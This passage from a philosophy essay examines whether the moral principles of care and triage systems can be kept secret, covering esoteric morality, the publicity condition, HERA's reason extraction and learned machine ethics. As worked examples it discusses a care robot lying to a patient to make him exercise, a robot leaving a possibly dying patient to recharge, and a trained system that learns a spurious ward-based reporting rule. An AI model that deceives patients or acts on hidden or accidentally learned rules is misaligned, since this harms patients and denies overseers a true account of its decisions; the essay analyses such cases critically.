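People also have less reason to believe someone's recommendations if they know that person accepts esoteric morality. Singer once argued that people should give the poor everything they can spare, but later proposed 10% of income. In *Singer and the Noble Lie*, Bryan Caplan suspected that Singer was hiding what utilitarianism requires because it puts people off. Singer answered fairly candidly in an interview reprinted in *Singer's Noble Lie Revisited*. He said that promoting 10% would be an example of esoteric morality if it raised more money than a stricter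 standard, but that he would tell anyone who thought the matter through and asked that giving more would be better. He added that he had not endorsed the 10% figure in recent years. If a company took the same view of secrecy and published its machine's principles, readers would have to ask whether these were the principles it used or the ones it thought they should hear.

### Principles fit to be announced

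In *Toward Perpetual Peace*, Kant held that an act affecting other people's rights is wrong if its maxim has to stay secret for the act to succeed. The care system's hidden exception seems to fail this test, since announcing it would defeat its purpose. The test can be very strict. Kant used it to argue that rebellion is always wrong, as Eggleston (2013) points out in *Rejecting the Publicity Condition*.

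The requirement that moral principles be fit to be openly known and taught is now called the publicity condition, largely because of the political philosopher John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls imagines people choosing principles for their society on the understanding that everyone will know them. They therefore have to consider the effects of everyone knowing the principles as well as the effects of everyone following them. These effects can differ, because people might all follow a principle without realising that others do.

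Kantians often object to secrecy because they think a principle must be justifiable to each person. If the hospital deceives a patient about the rules it applies to her, it can't justify the deception to her without ending it. Kantians also think that deceiving people about morality interferes with their ability to decide for themselves how to live, which they consider a grave wrong even when it causes no visible harm.

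Bernard Williams made a more political objection. He called Sidgwick's view "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of British colonial governors. The name suggests officials who teach the local people simple rules, break those rules themselves when they think it best, and never have to answer to the people they govern. Singer replies in the interview that the colonists' belief in their own superior wisdom was objectionable, but that esoteric morality doesn't depend on it. Singer's reply is true of the general, who only has to keep one pardon quiet. It is less convincing for a care system with a secret policy, because its designers make rules for people who can't question them and assume that they know better.

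De Lazari-Radek and Singer have a better reply to philosophers, such as Bernard Gert, who define morality as a public system. They argue that whether some acts are right only if they are kept secret is itself a moral question, which a definition of "morality" can't answer.

### A dispute among consequentialists

Some consequentialists reject esoteric morality too. Brad Hooker's rule-consequentialism judges acts by a moral code, and the code by the results of its general acceptance. In *Publicity in morality* (2010), he defends his view that moral rules must be suitable for people to know, teach and use to justify themselves to each other, which de Lazari-Radek and Singer had attacked. He points out that standard act-consequentialism also judges blame and punishment by their effects, so an act could be right even though other people ought to punish the agent for it. In an earlier book, Hooker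 called the kind of secrecy Sidgwick allowed "paternalistic duplicity" and said it would be wrong even if it maximised the total good.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer answer that this isn't a consequentialist reason, and Hooker partly agrees. He accepts the publicity condition because it fits our considered moral convictions. De Lazari-Radek and Singer also argue that he can't keep it without exceptions, because his code includes a rule about preventing disasters. Suppose an army can defend its country only if its soldiers, who can't judge when resistance is futile, always stay at their posts until ordered to retreat. One unusually perceptive soldier sees that his unit's position is hopeless and escapes. If he truthfully tells a television reporter that he was following the rule about disasters, other soldiers will start making their own judgments and the country will fall. The rule therefore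 seems to require him to lie about having used it.

The example is far-fetched, but it shows that Hooker's theory can permit secrecy in emergencies. De Lazari-Radek and Singer conclude that the two kinds of consequentialism would permit it in nearly the same circumstances. The two kinds could still differ over the care system, where the hidden exception brings a modest gain and prevents no disaster. An act-consequentialist could accept the exception if the risk of discovery were small enough, while Hooker would reject it.

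### Three versions of the condition

Eggleston distinguishes three versions of the publicity condition, from the weakest to the strongest:

- **The ban on self-effacing theories.** A moral theory is unacceptable if circumstances could arise in which it required everyone it applies to not to subscribe to it.
- **The ban on esoteric theories.** A theory is unacceptable if circumstances could arise in which it required even one such person not to subscribe to it.
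- **Rawls's publicity condition.** Everyone must be able to accept the theory and also acknowledge it publicly to everyone else.

Any theory that fails the weakest version also fails the other two, so Eggleston sets out to show that even the weakest is unreasonable.

He first argues that the ban begs the question. People can't stop believing a theory at will, so a theory can require them to abandon it only by requiring acts that would cause them to stop believing it, such as changing what schools teach. The ban therefore restricts which acts a theory may require. A consequentialist thinks that such acts, like all others, are right when they have the best results, and the ban assumes without argument that this view is false.

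His second argument is that almost every moral theory would violate the ban. Some theories, including ordinary common-sense morality, require people to prevent a disaster when they can do so with little sacrifice. If someone can prevent a disaster only by an act that makes everyone stop believing such a theory, the theory requires that act and so violates the ban. Kant's theory also violates it if the only alternative to telling a forbidden lie is an act that causes all rational beings to abandon Kantian ethics. A theory can avoid this problem only by making the duty to preserve people's belief in it more important than every other duty, including the duty not to kill innocent people. Eggleston thinks no reasonable theory would do that.

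The logic is hard to fault, though a strict Kantian could deny that morality would ever require the second option. But Eggleston acknowledges that such situations are unlikely to occur, and that a condition about the actual world might still be useful. A regulator would want that kind of condition. Patients need to know whether the hospital has good reason to hide a care system's principles now, not whether those principles would have to be secret in some bizarre possible world. A law requiring publication also doesn't have to be neutral between moral theories. A legislature can adopt and defend it as a substantive moral demand.

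### Who knows how heavy a burden is

In *What's wrong with esoteric morality*, Cholbi (2021) agrees that many objections to secrecy assume what they are meant to prove. His own objection concerns evidence and applies to esoteric theories, on which some people ought not to believe the true principles. It does not apply to indirect theories, which merely advise people to make everyday decisions by simpler rules. A care system that follows a fixed rule because the rule has good effects is indirect, and its makers can say so openly.

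Cholbi's argument is roughly as follows. Any moral theory, once people live by it, distributes benefits and burdens among them, and it is justified only if that distribution is. How heavy a burden is depends partly on how it feels, and people who haven't experienced it often can't tell how heavy it is. The people who bear it therefore have evidence that nobody else has. Their word isn't final, since some of them may be selfish or mistaken, but a theorist who doesn't consult them is missing essential evidence.

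The care system's designers may know more than patients about the probability of relapse, but probably not about how distressing it is for a patient when a supervisor comes to the bedside. If they never asked patients, they have little basis for scoring that distress as 4 instead of 6.

A defender of secrecy could accept all this and survey the patients about distress without revealing how the system uses their answers. Cholbi anticipates this and answers that if patients find their burdens unacceptable, the designers could change the values, the way the system combines them or the standard of right action. He sees no good reason to rely on the patients' views about burdens but ignore their views on these choices. This part of the argument is weaker, because the designers might respect the patients' judgment and still fear what would happen if everyone knew the rule. They could discuss the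 whole policy with a small panel of patients who agreed to keep it confidential. Cholbi would want everyone subject to the policy to have a say, but a sample could provide the evidence he values.

He also replies to Eggleston that people who all accept a theory might decide together, for the theory's own reasons, that some of them should stop using it during a crisis, much as a constitution can let a leader suspend some of its provisions. This shows that setting a theory aside can be compatible with publicity. However, Eggleston's imagined disasters make everyone stop believing the theory altogether, and a public decision beforehand wouldn't change that.

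### Publishing the design

The publicity condition needs a more practical form for machines, because a hospital can publish a great deal about a system without revealing its moral principles. In *Transparency as design publicity*, Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020) propose that the public should learn what a system is for and how well it serves that purpose. Their proposal is aimed at systems that learn from data and may be too complex for anyone to follow step by step.

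Design publicity, as Loi and colleagues call it, has four parts. The makers publish the system's goal, along with moral constraints such as fairness. They explain how they translated these into quantities a computer can work with. They report how well the system performs on those measures and what data they tested it on. Finally, they show that it applies the same rules to everyone. On the ward, the goal might be to prevent relapses without causing undue distress, and the translation would include the scores of 100 for a relapse and 4 for distress. Publishing the scores would let patients dispute them. Loi and colleagues want the makers' justification to be open to such criticism and to revision, though they don't expect it to be perfect.

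They contrast this with explanations that list the features behind one decision, such as telling an applicant that she would have got a loan with a higher income. This may help her get the next loan, but it assumes that lenders should judge people by income. Such explanations can miss discrimination, as with the system that classified moles. They can also wrongly suggest it, for example by showing that an applicant's race made a difference when the designers had included race to make the system's errors fairer. To tell whether the practice is fair, people need to know its purpose as well as its results.

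Loi and colleagues go further, arguing that if a system's design is justified and its users apply it consistently, all its decisions are justified, even those based on wrong predictions. They compare such a system to a just institution, whose results we accept because the procedure is fair. A rule-consequentialist may find this argument appealing. A deontologist should accept it only if the constraints include every right at stake. If the care system reports a patient who never consented, it wrongs her even if it treats everyone else the same way.

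### A triage rule that patients could game

Publishing a rule can also help people cheat. Muralidharan and Savulescu mention that people often value algorithmic transparency because it helps those affected plan how to avoid adverse decisions. An applicant who learns that a lender refused her a loan because of her debts might pay them off or hide them.

A hypothetical triage system decides who is treated first in an emergency department. One evening 100 people arrive, and the staff can see 20 of them immediately. The system picks those who mention a particular kind of chest pain. The ten people having heart attacks mention it, as do ten whose pain is harmless, so all the heart-attack patients get immediate care. If the hospital publishes the rule, 20 other people who don't want to wait might claim to have the pain. If the system then chose 20 of the 40 at random, only five heart-attack patients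 would be seen immediately on average. A quick test that exposed three quarters of the false claims would raise this to eight, because only 25 people would be competing for the 20 places.

Secrecy has drawbacks here too. Someone who has the pain but doesn't know the rule might not think it worth mentioning. If the rule leaks, people with friends on the staff will be the first to benefit.

However, the hospital can keep the chest-pain question secret without keeping any moral principle secret. The principle is that people in the most danger go first, and the question is only a way of finding out who they are. Schools do something similar when they tell pupils what an exam will cover but not what the questions are. This secrecy passes Kant's test because the hospital can announce that it withholds some questions to prevent cheating, and the system will still work. The hidden exception for refused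 doses fails the test because telling patients that the care system ignores some refusals would encourage them to refuse.

Design publicity works well in this case. The hospital could publish what it counts as an emergency, how many patients it would fast-track unnecessarily to avoid missing one emergency, and how often the system misses emergencies in different groups of patients. Nobody could learn from this what to say at the desk to get fast-tracked. The table shows what each side could disclose.

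| View | To everyone, before the system is used | To a patient who asks why she waited | To an independent inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act-consequentialism | The goal and results, and as much else as does more good than harm | The grounds, unless telling her would do more harm than good | The full rule, if the inspector can keep it secret |
| Hooker's rule-consequentialism | The moral rules, including a rule that lets hospitals withhold test questions | Which moral rule applied, and that the hospital is withholding a detail | The full rule, and evidence that the public rules have good effects |
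| Kantian deontology | The principles, the reasons for them, and the fact that some questions are secret | A truthful account of the grounds, with any omission acknowledged | The full rule, and the hospital's reasons for adopting it |

Under all three views, the hospital could also publish the secret question after replacing it. Singer's policy of being candid with anyone who asks wouldn't work here, since the people who ask might be planning to cheat. Instead, an inspector could check the patient's case for her, much as EU law lets an authority or court examine a company's trade secrets. The views differ most over whether the hospital may hide that it has a secret question. Sidgwick's reasoning would allow this if patients who knew the question existed would try to guess it. Hooker and the Kantian would object, because patients would then have a false idea of the rules they were living under.

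The conflict is harder to avoid when people can game the moral principle itself. Suppose the triage system gives some priority to parents of small children, for the same reason that the general spared the deserter. If the hospital announces this, people without children will claim to have them, and staff can't check birth certificates in an emergency. An act-consequentialist could keep the priority and hide it. Hooker would have to ask whether the priority would still do good if everyone knew about it, and drop it if the false claims outweighed the benefit. A Kantian would object that the hospital made a childless patient wait an extra hour because of a principle it could never admit to her, so she can't argue that the principle is unfair.

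## Reading reasons out of a programmed system

Critics have to take a hospital's word for why its care system made a decision, unless they can get the reasons from the program. This is possible if the designers wrote a moral principle into the program as a logical formula. Another program can then work out which facts made the formula true or false in a particular case, and those facts are the reasons for the verdict. Researchers have built such programs and run them on small invented dilemmas. The explanations are precise and easy to check, but they depend on numbers and assumptions that somebody chose beforehand.

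### The HERA system

*The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) describes a software library for hybrid ethical reasoning agents. The library lets a robot judge the same act by several principles, including utilitarianism, double effect and a rule against causing harm. The paper gives three reasons for using more than one principle. An act that passes several principles is likely to be acceptable to more people. If the principles disagree, the robot can hesitate and ask someone. Designers can also give robots different personalities by giving them different moral views.

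HERA doesn't interpret situations for itself. A person describes each one in a causal model, which has six parts:

- **A**, the acts available to the agent
- **C**, the possible consequences
- **F**, equations stating what brings about each consequence
- **I**, what the agent intends by each act
- **u**, a value for each act and consequence, positive if it is good and negative if it is bad
- **W**, the agent's options, each of which consists of performing exactly one of the acts

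A moral principle is a formula about such a model. An act is permissible under the principle if the formula is true when the agent performs the act. Some of the formulas are very short. For example, HERA's "deontological principle" only tests whether the value of the act is at least zero, according to the code printed in *Berechnung von Gründen unter verschiedenen ethischen Prinzipien* (Möllney, 2019), a thesis written for the project.

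### Two people on the tracks

In 2019, Lindner and Möllney, in *Extracting Reasons for Moral Judgments Under Various Ethical Principles*, gave HERA a way to explain its verdicts. Their example is a runaway trolley that will kill person 1 unless a bystander pulls a lever. Pulling the lever sends the trolley onto another track, where it will kill person 2. If D1 and D2 are the two deaths, the equations are:

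D1 := ¬pull

D2 := pull

The symbol := means "happens exactly when" and ¬ means "not". Each death is worth −1 and each survival +1, while pulling and refraining are both worth 0. The bystander intends to save person 1 by pulling.

A consequence is bad if its value is below zero. (The published definition has the inequality the wrong way round, but the worked examples use it correctly.) An act causes a consequence if both occur and the consequence wouldn't have occurred without the act. The do-no-harm principle then says that for every consequence *c*:

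Bad(c) → ¬Causes(act, c)

In words, an act must not cause a bad consequence. Pulling the lever fails this test because person 2 would otherwise have lived. Refraining passes because the model treats it as a separate act that appears in none of the equations. Deleting it therefore doesn't make the bystander pull the lever, and person 1 still dies.

The program could explain the verdict on refraining by printing the whole formula, but even in this tiny case that means four conditionals containing eight different conditions. Lindner and Möllney look for something shorter. When the bystander refrains, person 1 dies and person 2 survives. Refraining can't have caused anything that didn't happen, so only these two outcomes matter, and the formula reduces to:

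(¬Causes(refrain, D1) ∨ ¬Bad(D1)) ∧ (¬Causes(refrain, ¬D2) ∨ ¬Bad(¬D2))

The symbol ∨ means "or", so at least one condition in each bracket has to hold. Taking one condition from each bracket gives four combinations that guarantee the verdict. Each combination is a prime implicant, a set of conditions that guarantees a formula is true but would no longer do so if any condition were removed. A sufficient reason is a prime implicant that holds in the actual case.

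| Conditions that would make refraining permissible | Do they hold? |
|---|---|
| Refraining doesn't cause person 1's death, and it doesn't cause person 2's survival | Yes |
| Refraining doesn't cause person 1's death, and person 2's survival isn't bad | Yes |
| Person 1's death isn't bad, and refraining doesn't cause person 2's survival | No, because the death is bad |
| Person 1's death isn't bad, and person 2's survival isn't bad | No, because the death is bad |

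The program can therefore give either of the top two rows as a sufficient reason.

A necessary reason is a condition without which the verdict would have been different. The program finds necessary reasons by computing prime implicates. A prime implicate is a set of conditions joined by "or", at least one of which must hold if the formula is true. No condition can be removed from the set without losing that guarantee. Here the prime implicates are the two brackets. Person 1's death is bad in this model, so the first bracket can be true only if refraining doesn't cause that death. The program reports this as a necessary reason. It also reports, from the second bracket, that person 2's survival must not be both bad and caused by refraining.

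These answers are correct, but the remark about person 2's survival is a strange explanation. Lindner and Möllney therefore adapt an idea from the philosopher J. L. Mackie and look for necessary reasons that are also part of a sufficient reason. Only one reason qualifies, and it gives the explanation most people would expect, which is that refraining is permissible because it doesn't cause the death of person 1.

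The program negates the formula and repeats the procedure for pulling the lever. The sufficient reason is that person 2's death is bad and pulling the lever causes it. Each of these two parts is also a necessary reason.

Because the program derives these reasons from the formula that produced the verdict, it can't cite a consideration that played no part in the test. It couldn't, for example, report a patient because of her tone of voice and then give her comfort as the reason. A sufficient reason is more useful to an auditor who wants to know what the system will do in similar cases. A patient who wants a different result needs a necessary reason, because it identifies what would have to change. Similarly, the EU's Court of Justice suggested telling the phone company's customer how different data would have changed her result.

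### When either death would be enough

The short explanation isn't always available. Suppose that pulling the lever would kill both people. There are now two sufficient reasons for forbidding it:

Bad(D1) ∧ Causes(pull, D1)

Bad(D2) ∧ Causes(pull, D2)

Neither reason is necessary, since the other is enough on its own. Pulling becomes permissible only if something changes in both lines, so each necessary reason combines a condition from one line with a condition from the other. One of the four such reasons is "pulling causes D1 or pulling causes D2". None of the four is part of a single sufficient reason, so the program can't produce the concise explanation it gave before.

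An action can be wrong for two reasons, each sufficient on its own. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and it can make a true explanation misleading if the explanation gives only one of the reasons. Suppose a care system reports a patient who never consented to reports and whom the hospital had promised privacy. Either fact might be enough to make the report wrong. If the hospital hears only about the missing consent, it may ask her to sign a form and go on breaking its promise. The hospital needs to know both facts, and that either would have been enough.

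### Comparing one plan with another

Robots usually carry out sequences of acts, and people often want to know why a robot chose one sequence rather than another. An answer to that question is called a contrastive explanation. In *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2020) describe a care robot that is meant to get an elderly man called Frank to exercise. It can beg him, or it can lie that it will be decommissioned if he doesn't stay healthy. Comparing the two plans under deontology, their program outputs the explanation that the plan to lie is impermissible because lying to Frank is bad, whereas the plan to beg is permissible because begging isn't.

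*Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (Krarup, Lindner and colleagues, 2022) sets out the method in full, using the more familiar trolley case with five people on one track and one on the other. The death of the five is worth −5 and their survival +5, while the death of the one is worth −1 and their survival +1. Both acts are worth 0.

Deontology permits both acts, because neither has a negative value. Utilitarianism adds up the values in each end state and permits only pulling, because refraining gives −5 + 1 = −4 and pulling gives 5 − 1 = 4. Do-no-harm permits only refraining, because pulling brings about a death.

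Suppose that a planning system follows do-no-harm and advises a railway conductor to refrain. The conductor doesn't understand why it would let five people die. The explanation then proceeds as follows:

1. The conductor asks why the system refrained rather than pulling the lever, and selects the principle to apply, in this case do-no-harm.
2. The program adds two requirements to the planning problem: the plan must include pulling the lever, and it must satisfy do-no-harm.
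3. The planner searches for such a plan. None exists, so the program drops the moral requirement and finds a plan that just includes pulling the lever.
4. The program extracts the reason for the verdict on each plan, using Lindner and Möllney's method.
5. It states the difference: refraining is permissible because it doesn't cause the five deaths, while pulling is impermissible because it causes the one.
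6. The conductor can ask another question, about a different act or under a different principle.

The search in step 3 makes this explanation more informative than one of the original plan alone. If the planner had found a way to pull the lever without causing a death, the conductor would have learned of an option the system had passed over. A consequentialist needs this kind of information, as the neglected second reminder showed.

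However, the exchange can go wrong. In the example, the conductor asks again and selects utilitarianism. The program now reports that refraining is permissible under do-no-harm and that pulling is permissible under utilitarianism, because five saved lives are better than one. The conductor likes this answer and pulls the lever. Both statements are true, but each applies a different principle to a different act. The program does not report that utilitarianism forbids refraining, or give a reason to prefer either principle. Krarup and colleagues allow the questions to continue until the user understands the plan or finds one that meets their moral standards. Under the second condition, users could easily keep asking until they find a principle that permits what they already wanted to do.

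### What each principle has to inspect

The explanations are all short, but some require much more computation than others. In *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (2019; journal version 2020), Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel analysed how hard it is to check a finished plan against each principle. They measured how the computation grows as plans and situations get larger, much as Stenseke did with the salad bar.

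| Principle | What the checker must inspect | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Deontology | The value of each act in the plan | Grows in proportion to the length of the plan |
| Do-no-harm | Whether leaving out any combination of acts would have avoided a harm | co-NP-complete |
| Double effect | The values of acts, goals and the end state, and whether any harm was a means to a goal | co-NP-complete |
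| Utilitarianism | Every end state the agent could have reached | PSPACE-complete |

When a problem is co-NP-complete, one counterexample shows that a plan fails, and a computer can check the counterexample quickly. To show that a plan passes, the computer has to rule out every counterexample, and no known method does this quickly in all cases. PSPACE-complete problems are at least as hard, and computer scientists generally believe they are harder.

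Do-no-harm is difficult to check because the acts in a plan can interact. Suppose a robot gives a patient two pills, either of which would cause the same rash. The patient would still get the rash if the robot left out one pill, so a program that tested the acts one at a time would report that neither pill caused it. The program has to test leaving out both. Comparing the whole plan with doing nothing isn't enough either. If a robot treats a rash and then gives the patient a pill that brings it back, she ends up no worse off than if the robot had done nothing, but she would have been cured without the pill. A plan with 30 acts has more than a billion combinations of acts to leave out.

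Krarup and colleagues avoid this search with a simpler definition, in which a plan causes a fact if the fact is true at the end and is a listed effect of some act in the plan. This is quick to check, but the result depends on how the modeller described the act. Under this definition, a plan to pull the lever causes a death if "one person dies" is listed as an effect of pulling it, but not if pulling only moves the lever and the trolley's movement is a separate event. Lindner and colleagues describe the trolley in the second way, so they need their counterfactual test to connect the lever to the death.

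Utilitarian plans are hard to check because some long and unlikely sequence of acts might always lead to a better end state. Lindner and colleagues prove that checking them is at least as hard as planning in general. They construct a case in which answering the moral question also reveals whether an arbitrary planning puzzle has a solution. They add two acts to the puzzle, each worth 1. The first is easy, and the agent can perform the second only after solving the puzzle. A plan with just the easy act totals 1, so it is permissible only if the puzzle has no solution, because otherwise the agent could have reached 2.

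A program can show that a plan is impermissible under utilitarianism by presenting a better one, which a critic can examine. To show that a plan is permissible, it has to establish that no better end state is reachable, and a critic usually can't verify this without repeating the search. Even a repeated search covers only the acts in the model, so if nobody included a second reminder among the care system's acts, the search won't consider it.

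The same paper considers Asimov's first law, which forbids a robot to harm people or let them come to harm. Lindner and colleagues formalise it so that a plan is impermissible if any harm remains that another plan would have prevented. Checking a plan against this rule is as hard as checking it against utilitarianism. In the trolley case the rule forbids both options, since each leaves a death that the other would have avoided. A program could explain why each option is forbidden, but the bystander would still have no permissible one.

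Extracting reasons takes more computation than reaching a verdict, because the program has to find all the prime implicants, and their number can grow exponentially. In the two-person case, Lindner and Möllney's program explained the verdict under the do-no-harm principle very quickly, but explaining the one under double effect took several minutes on an ordinary desktop computer. Lindner and Möllney expected better algorithms to help. The program could have explained a report to a patient afterwards, but it was too slow to give reasons before a robot had to act.

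### Weighing reasons under uncertainty

HERA's equations specify what will happen but not how likely it is. If a patient has a 6% risk of relapse, the modeller has to write either that the patient will relapse or that she won't. *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability* (Baum, Hermanns and Speith, 2019) proposed a way to combine uncertainty with ranked moral principles and to get an explanation from the process. Kolker (2023) later implemented a programmed approach for acts with uncertain results.

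Their example is a hospital robot that looks after up to three patients in separate rooms. When a patient calls, the robot can respond or recharge its battery. The call doesn't reveal whether the patient needs a glass of water or resuscitation, because patients who could set the priority might always choose the highest. (The triage system had the same problem.) The robot knows only how probable each task is.

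Baum and colleagues first consider giving the robot a value function and letting it maximise expected value. They object that this could lead it to abandon a dying patient. Suppose it has enough power to resuscitate her but not to then return to the charging station, and it expects several more emergencies. Recharging might then have the higher expected value. Some ethicists would say the robot ought to save her anyway. Even those who disagree might not want to build a robot that would leave her, because people who saw this would stop trusting it.

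They therefore add principles of the form "if this is the case, these options are permissible". In one version, the robot must answer if the task has high priority. It must recharge if the task has low priority and it lacks the power to do the task and return. Otherwise it may do either. If the robot knew everything relevant, it could discard the impermissible options and pick the most useful one left.

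The robot doesn't know what the patient wants, so for each possible task and each principle that would apply to it, the robot constructs an argument for the permitted options. The argument's strength is the task's probability multiplied by the principle's weight. For each option, the robot adds the strengths of the supporting arguments to the option's expected value, then chooses the option with the highest total. It stores the arguments and their connections as a graph, which can later be used to build an explanation.

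In an invented case, the battery is low. There is a 10% chance that the patient needs resuscitation and a 90% chance that she wants water. The principle about emergencies has a weight of 50, and the one about saving power has a weight of 10.

| Option | Strength of the moral arguments | Expected value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer the request | 0.1 × 50 = 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Recharge | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 3 | 12 |

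The robot recharges. With the record, a critic could repeat the calculation and see what would have changed the result. The robot would have answered if the chance of an emergency had been above about 18%, or if the principle about emergencies had had a weight above 100. A consequentialist can dispute the probability and the expected values, while a deontologist can see which duty was outweighed and by what.

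She may be appalled to see that the robot has left a patient who had a one in ten chance of needing resuscitation. Baum and colleagues concede that their method can't guarantee that the robot will always attempt a rescue. Designers could give some principles infinite weight, but then the slightest chance of an emergency would keep the robot from recharging. Baum and colleagues think that especially dangerous systems, such as autonomous weapons, need rules that no calculation can override.

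The robot's choice also depends on how it combines the numbers. Baum and colleagues compare an option that scores 18 for moral support and 3 for expected value with one that scores 10 for each. The first wins 21 to 20 if the robot adds the scores, but loses 54 to 100 if it multiplies them. They chose addition, though they say this isn't final. They also leave open how to turn the graph into an explanation that people can use.

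They conclude that the robot's behaviour would always be justifiable, even if nobody could verify that it was ethical. This conclusion is too strong, because the graph explains why the robot recharged, but the decision was right only if the weights were acceptable, and the graph contains no argument for setting them at 50 and 10.

### Who chose the numbers?

HERA has the same problem with its values. Its deontological principle permits pulling the lever only because the modellers gave that act a value of 0. Lindner and Möllney acknowledge that many textbooks say deontology forbids pulling, and that a negative value would give this result. In the complexity paper, pulling the lever is worth 0, but pushing a man off a bridge to stop a trolley is worth −1. The program can report that pushing is bad, but it can't explain why pushing is worse than pulling. Philosophers have debated that question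 for decades, and the modellers built their answer into the values they assigned before the program ran.

This also explains why deontology is so easy to compute. The hard part is making the moral judgments needed to score the acts, and Kant's test of whether everyone could adopt a maxim would require much more than looking up a number. Lindner, in *Felix Lindner Publications*, describes a more ambitious formula, developed with Bentzen, for Kant's rule against treating people merely as means. It considers how acts affect people, but it can't satisfactorily handle one of Kant's own cases.

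Assigning a negative utility to a different part of a model can change the explanation even if the verdict stays the same. In the 2017 HERA paper's example, a care robot lies to get Mr Smith to exercise. Lindner and colleagues say a modeller can assign the utility of −1 either to the lie itself or to the false belief it causes. The principle of double effect forbids the lie in both models, in the first because lying is a bad act and in the second because the robot uses a bad effect as a means to a good one. HERA's deontological principle would forbid the lie only in the first model.

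At least readers can inspect these choices. Möllney's thesis includes a model of a hijacked plane, which the government can shoot down before it hits an occupied building. The file assigns −1 to each death and −1 to the loss of the building. Anyone who thinks a building is worth less than a life can point to the line that sets its value and demand a different number.

Intentions are harder to check because the modeller lists them. A hospital that humiliates patients into taking their medication could write that it intends only to help them. Double effect provides some protection, because the program uses the equations to determine whether a harm is a means. If the equations make patients' compliance depend on their distress at the reports, the program will forbid the reports, whatever intention the hospital lists. To get the reports permitted, the hospital would have to misdescribe how they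 work as well as why it sends them.

Even an accurate model can produce explanations that mislead people who don't know its definitions. In another dilemma from the 2017 paper, a boat will sink and drown everyone unless the crew throws the biggest person overboard. By HERA's definition of causation, throwing him into the sea doesn't cause his death, because he would have drowned anyway. Someone who heard this explanation without knowing the definition would probably think the program was broken.

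The explanations also don't justify the principle they rely on. Lindner and Möllney point out that someone who doesn't know the do-no-harm principle may ask why causing a death makes an act impermissible, and the formula doesn't explain this. A reason why an act is permissible also doesn't explain why anyone would do it. They borrow an example from the philosopher Michael Stocker, in which someone visits a friend in hospital. Saying "I'm visiting you because it causes no harm" would be hurtful, because the friend hopes that the visitor cares about them. Similarly, HERA could explain to a patient why the hospital was allowed to report her, but she may want to know why it wanted to. Hooker and Kim's action plans, which people have to supply, are meant to answer that question.

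The labels can also lead critics to look for the wrong facts. Lindner and Möllney call do-no-harm a consequentialist principle because it is concerned with what acts bring about. But in their own case, one person dies and one survives whatever the bystander does, so both end states have a total value of 0. Do-no-harm still permits refraining and forbids pulling, so it must depend on whether the agent caused the harm or allowed it, rather than on how good the outcome is. Baum and colleagues describe consequentialist theories as concerned solely with outcomes, and do-no-harm doesn't fit that definition. A consequentialist could count killing as an extra bad outcome, but enough additional deaths on the other track would outweigh it, whereas do-no-harm would forbid pulling however many deaths were added.

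A robot can rely less on its modeller's values if it learns what people value. Lindner and colleagues try this with a robot that is uncertain whether baking a cake or killing three people is right. It starts with four models, which cover every combination of cakes and deaths being good or bad, and assigns them equal probability. It then observes someone praising a cake and someone condemning a death. It now assigns an 80% probability to utilitarianism permitting baking the cake and a 20% probability to it permitting the killing. To explain these probabilities, the robot's makers would have to say whose reactions it observed and why they assumed that people are four times as likely to praise something good as something bad.

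## What more is needed when the ethics is learned

Suppose a hospital trains two care systems on its nurses' past decisions about whether to report refused doses. In a three-month trial, both systems report the same patients, and the nurses agree with every decision. One system has learned to report refusals by patients who have consented to reports, and the other to report refusals on the east ward, where every patient happened to have signed the consent form. If a patient who never signed later moves to the east ward and refuses a dose, only the second system will report it.

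When a system learns its ethics, its makers have to find out what it learned. They also have to disclose where its examples or rewards came from, whose judgments they reflect, how the system treats cases unlike those in its training, and whether later training has changed its behaviour.

### Many principles fit the same verdicts

Good conduct doesn't show which principle a system follows, because any finite set of verdicts fits many principles. Philosophers call this underdetermination. Suppose each case has *n* features, such as consent or the ward, and each feature is either present or absent. There are then 2ⁿ possible cases. If trainers give verdicts on *k* of them, the number of different rules that still fit is

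2^(2ⁿ − k)

Ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 possible cases. Verdicts on 1,000 of them leave 24 open, so more than 16 million rules (2²⁴) fit every verdict so far.

Most of the rules that fit the training examples are absurd, and learning methods usually favour simple rules. But this preference helps only if the right principle is simpler than the accidental patterns in the examples, and "report refusals on the east ward" is as simple as any rule about consent.

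The argument also applies to people, since a nurse's spotless record fits many principles too. Her colleagues can reasonably assume that she doesn't think the ward matters morally, but that assumption is less safe for a machine. Machines are easier to test, however. Testing both systems on an invented east ward patient who hasn't consented would distinguish them, provided somebody thought the ward might be a factor.

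In *Minimum Levels of Interpretability for Artificial Moral Agents*, Vijayaraghavan and Badea (2023) make a similar point about the Moral Turing Test. A machine that had memorised enough cases and acceptable answers would pass, but passing would not guarantee how it would handle other cases.

If two principles agree on every possible case, testing a system's behavior can't show which one it follows. For example, a rule requiring consent could be adopted for its effects or out of respect for patients, and the verdicts would be the same. A deontologist who judges acts by their reasons would therefore need more than a complete list of the system's verdicts.

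### Whose judgments the examples carry

Designers have proposed different sources of moral examples. The Andersons took their verdicts from a discussion of similar cases by two bioethicists, Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, and assumed that other bioethicists would agree. Rafal Rzepka and Kenji Araki suggested that machines learn from opinions and behaviour described on the web, since most people behave ethically without studying ethics. *A minimalist model of the artificial autonomous moral agent (AAMA)* also proposes learning from data on how people typically behave.

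How people typically behave may not be a good guide to how they should behave. In *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning of Multi-Agent Ethically-Aligned Behaviours*, Chaput, Boissier and Guillermin (2023) discuss a system by Wu and Lin that receives one reward for doing its task and another for acting like an average person. Chaput and colleagues object that people sometimes drive too fast or act out of spite, so a regulator, an ethicist or a concerned citizen would have to inspect the data, which could be tedious and difficult if the dataset is large.

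The nurses' decisions have the same problem, since they include nights when the nurses were too busy to report anyone. A consequentialist would want to know whether the nurses ever found out which unreported patients relapsed. If they didn't, their decisions are poor evidence about what works. A deontologist would want to know why the nurses reported the patients they did, and a file containing only "reported" or "not reported" doesn't include their reasons.

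### A rule learned from ethicists

Learned ethics can still be readable. One of the Andersons' early systems used inductive logic programming, a method that searches for logical rules to cover a set of examples. The Andersons scored each option from −2 to 2 on three duties: avoiding harm, providing benefit and respecting autonomy. As Hooker and Kim reconstruct the scores for the refused dose, they are:

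Notify: (0, 1, −2)

Don't notify: (0, −1, 2)

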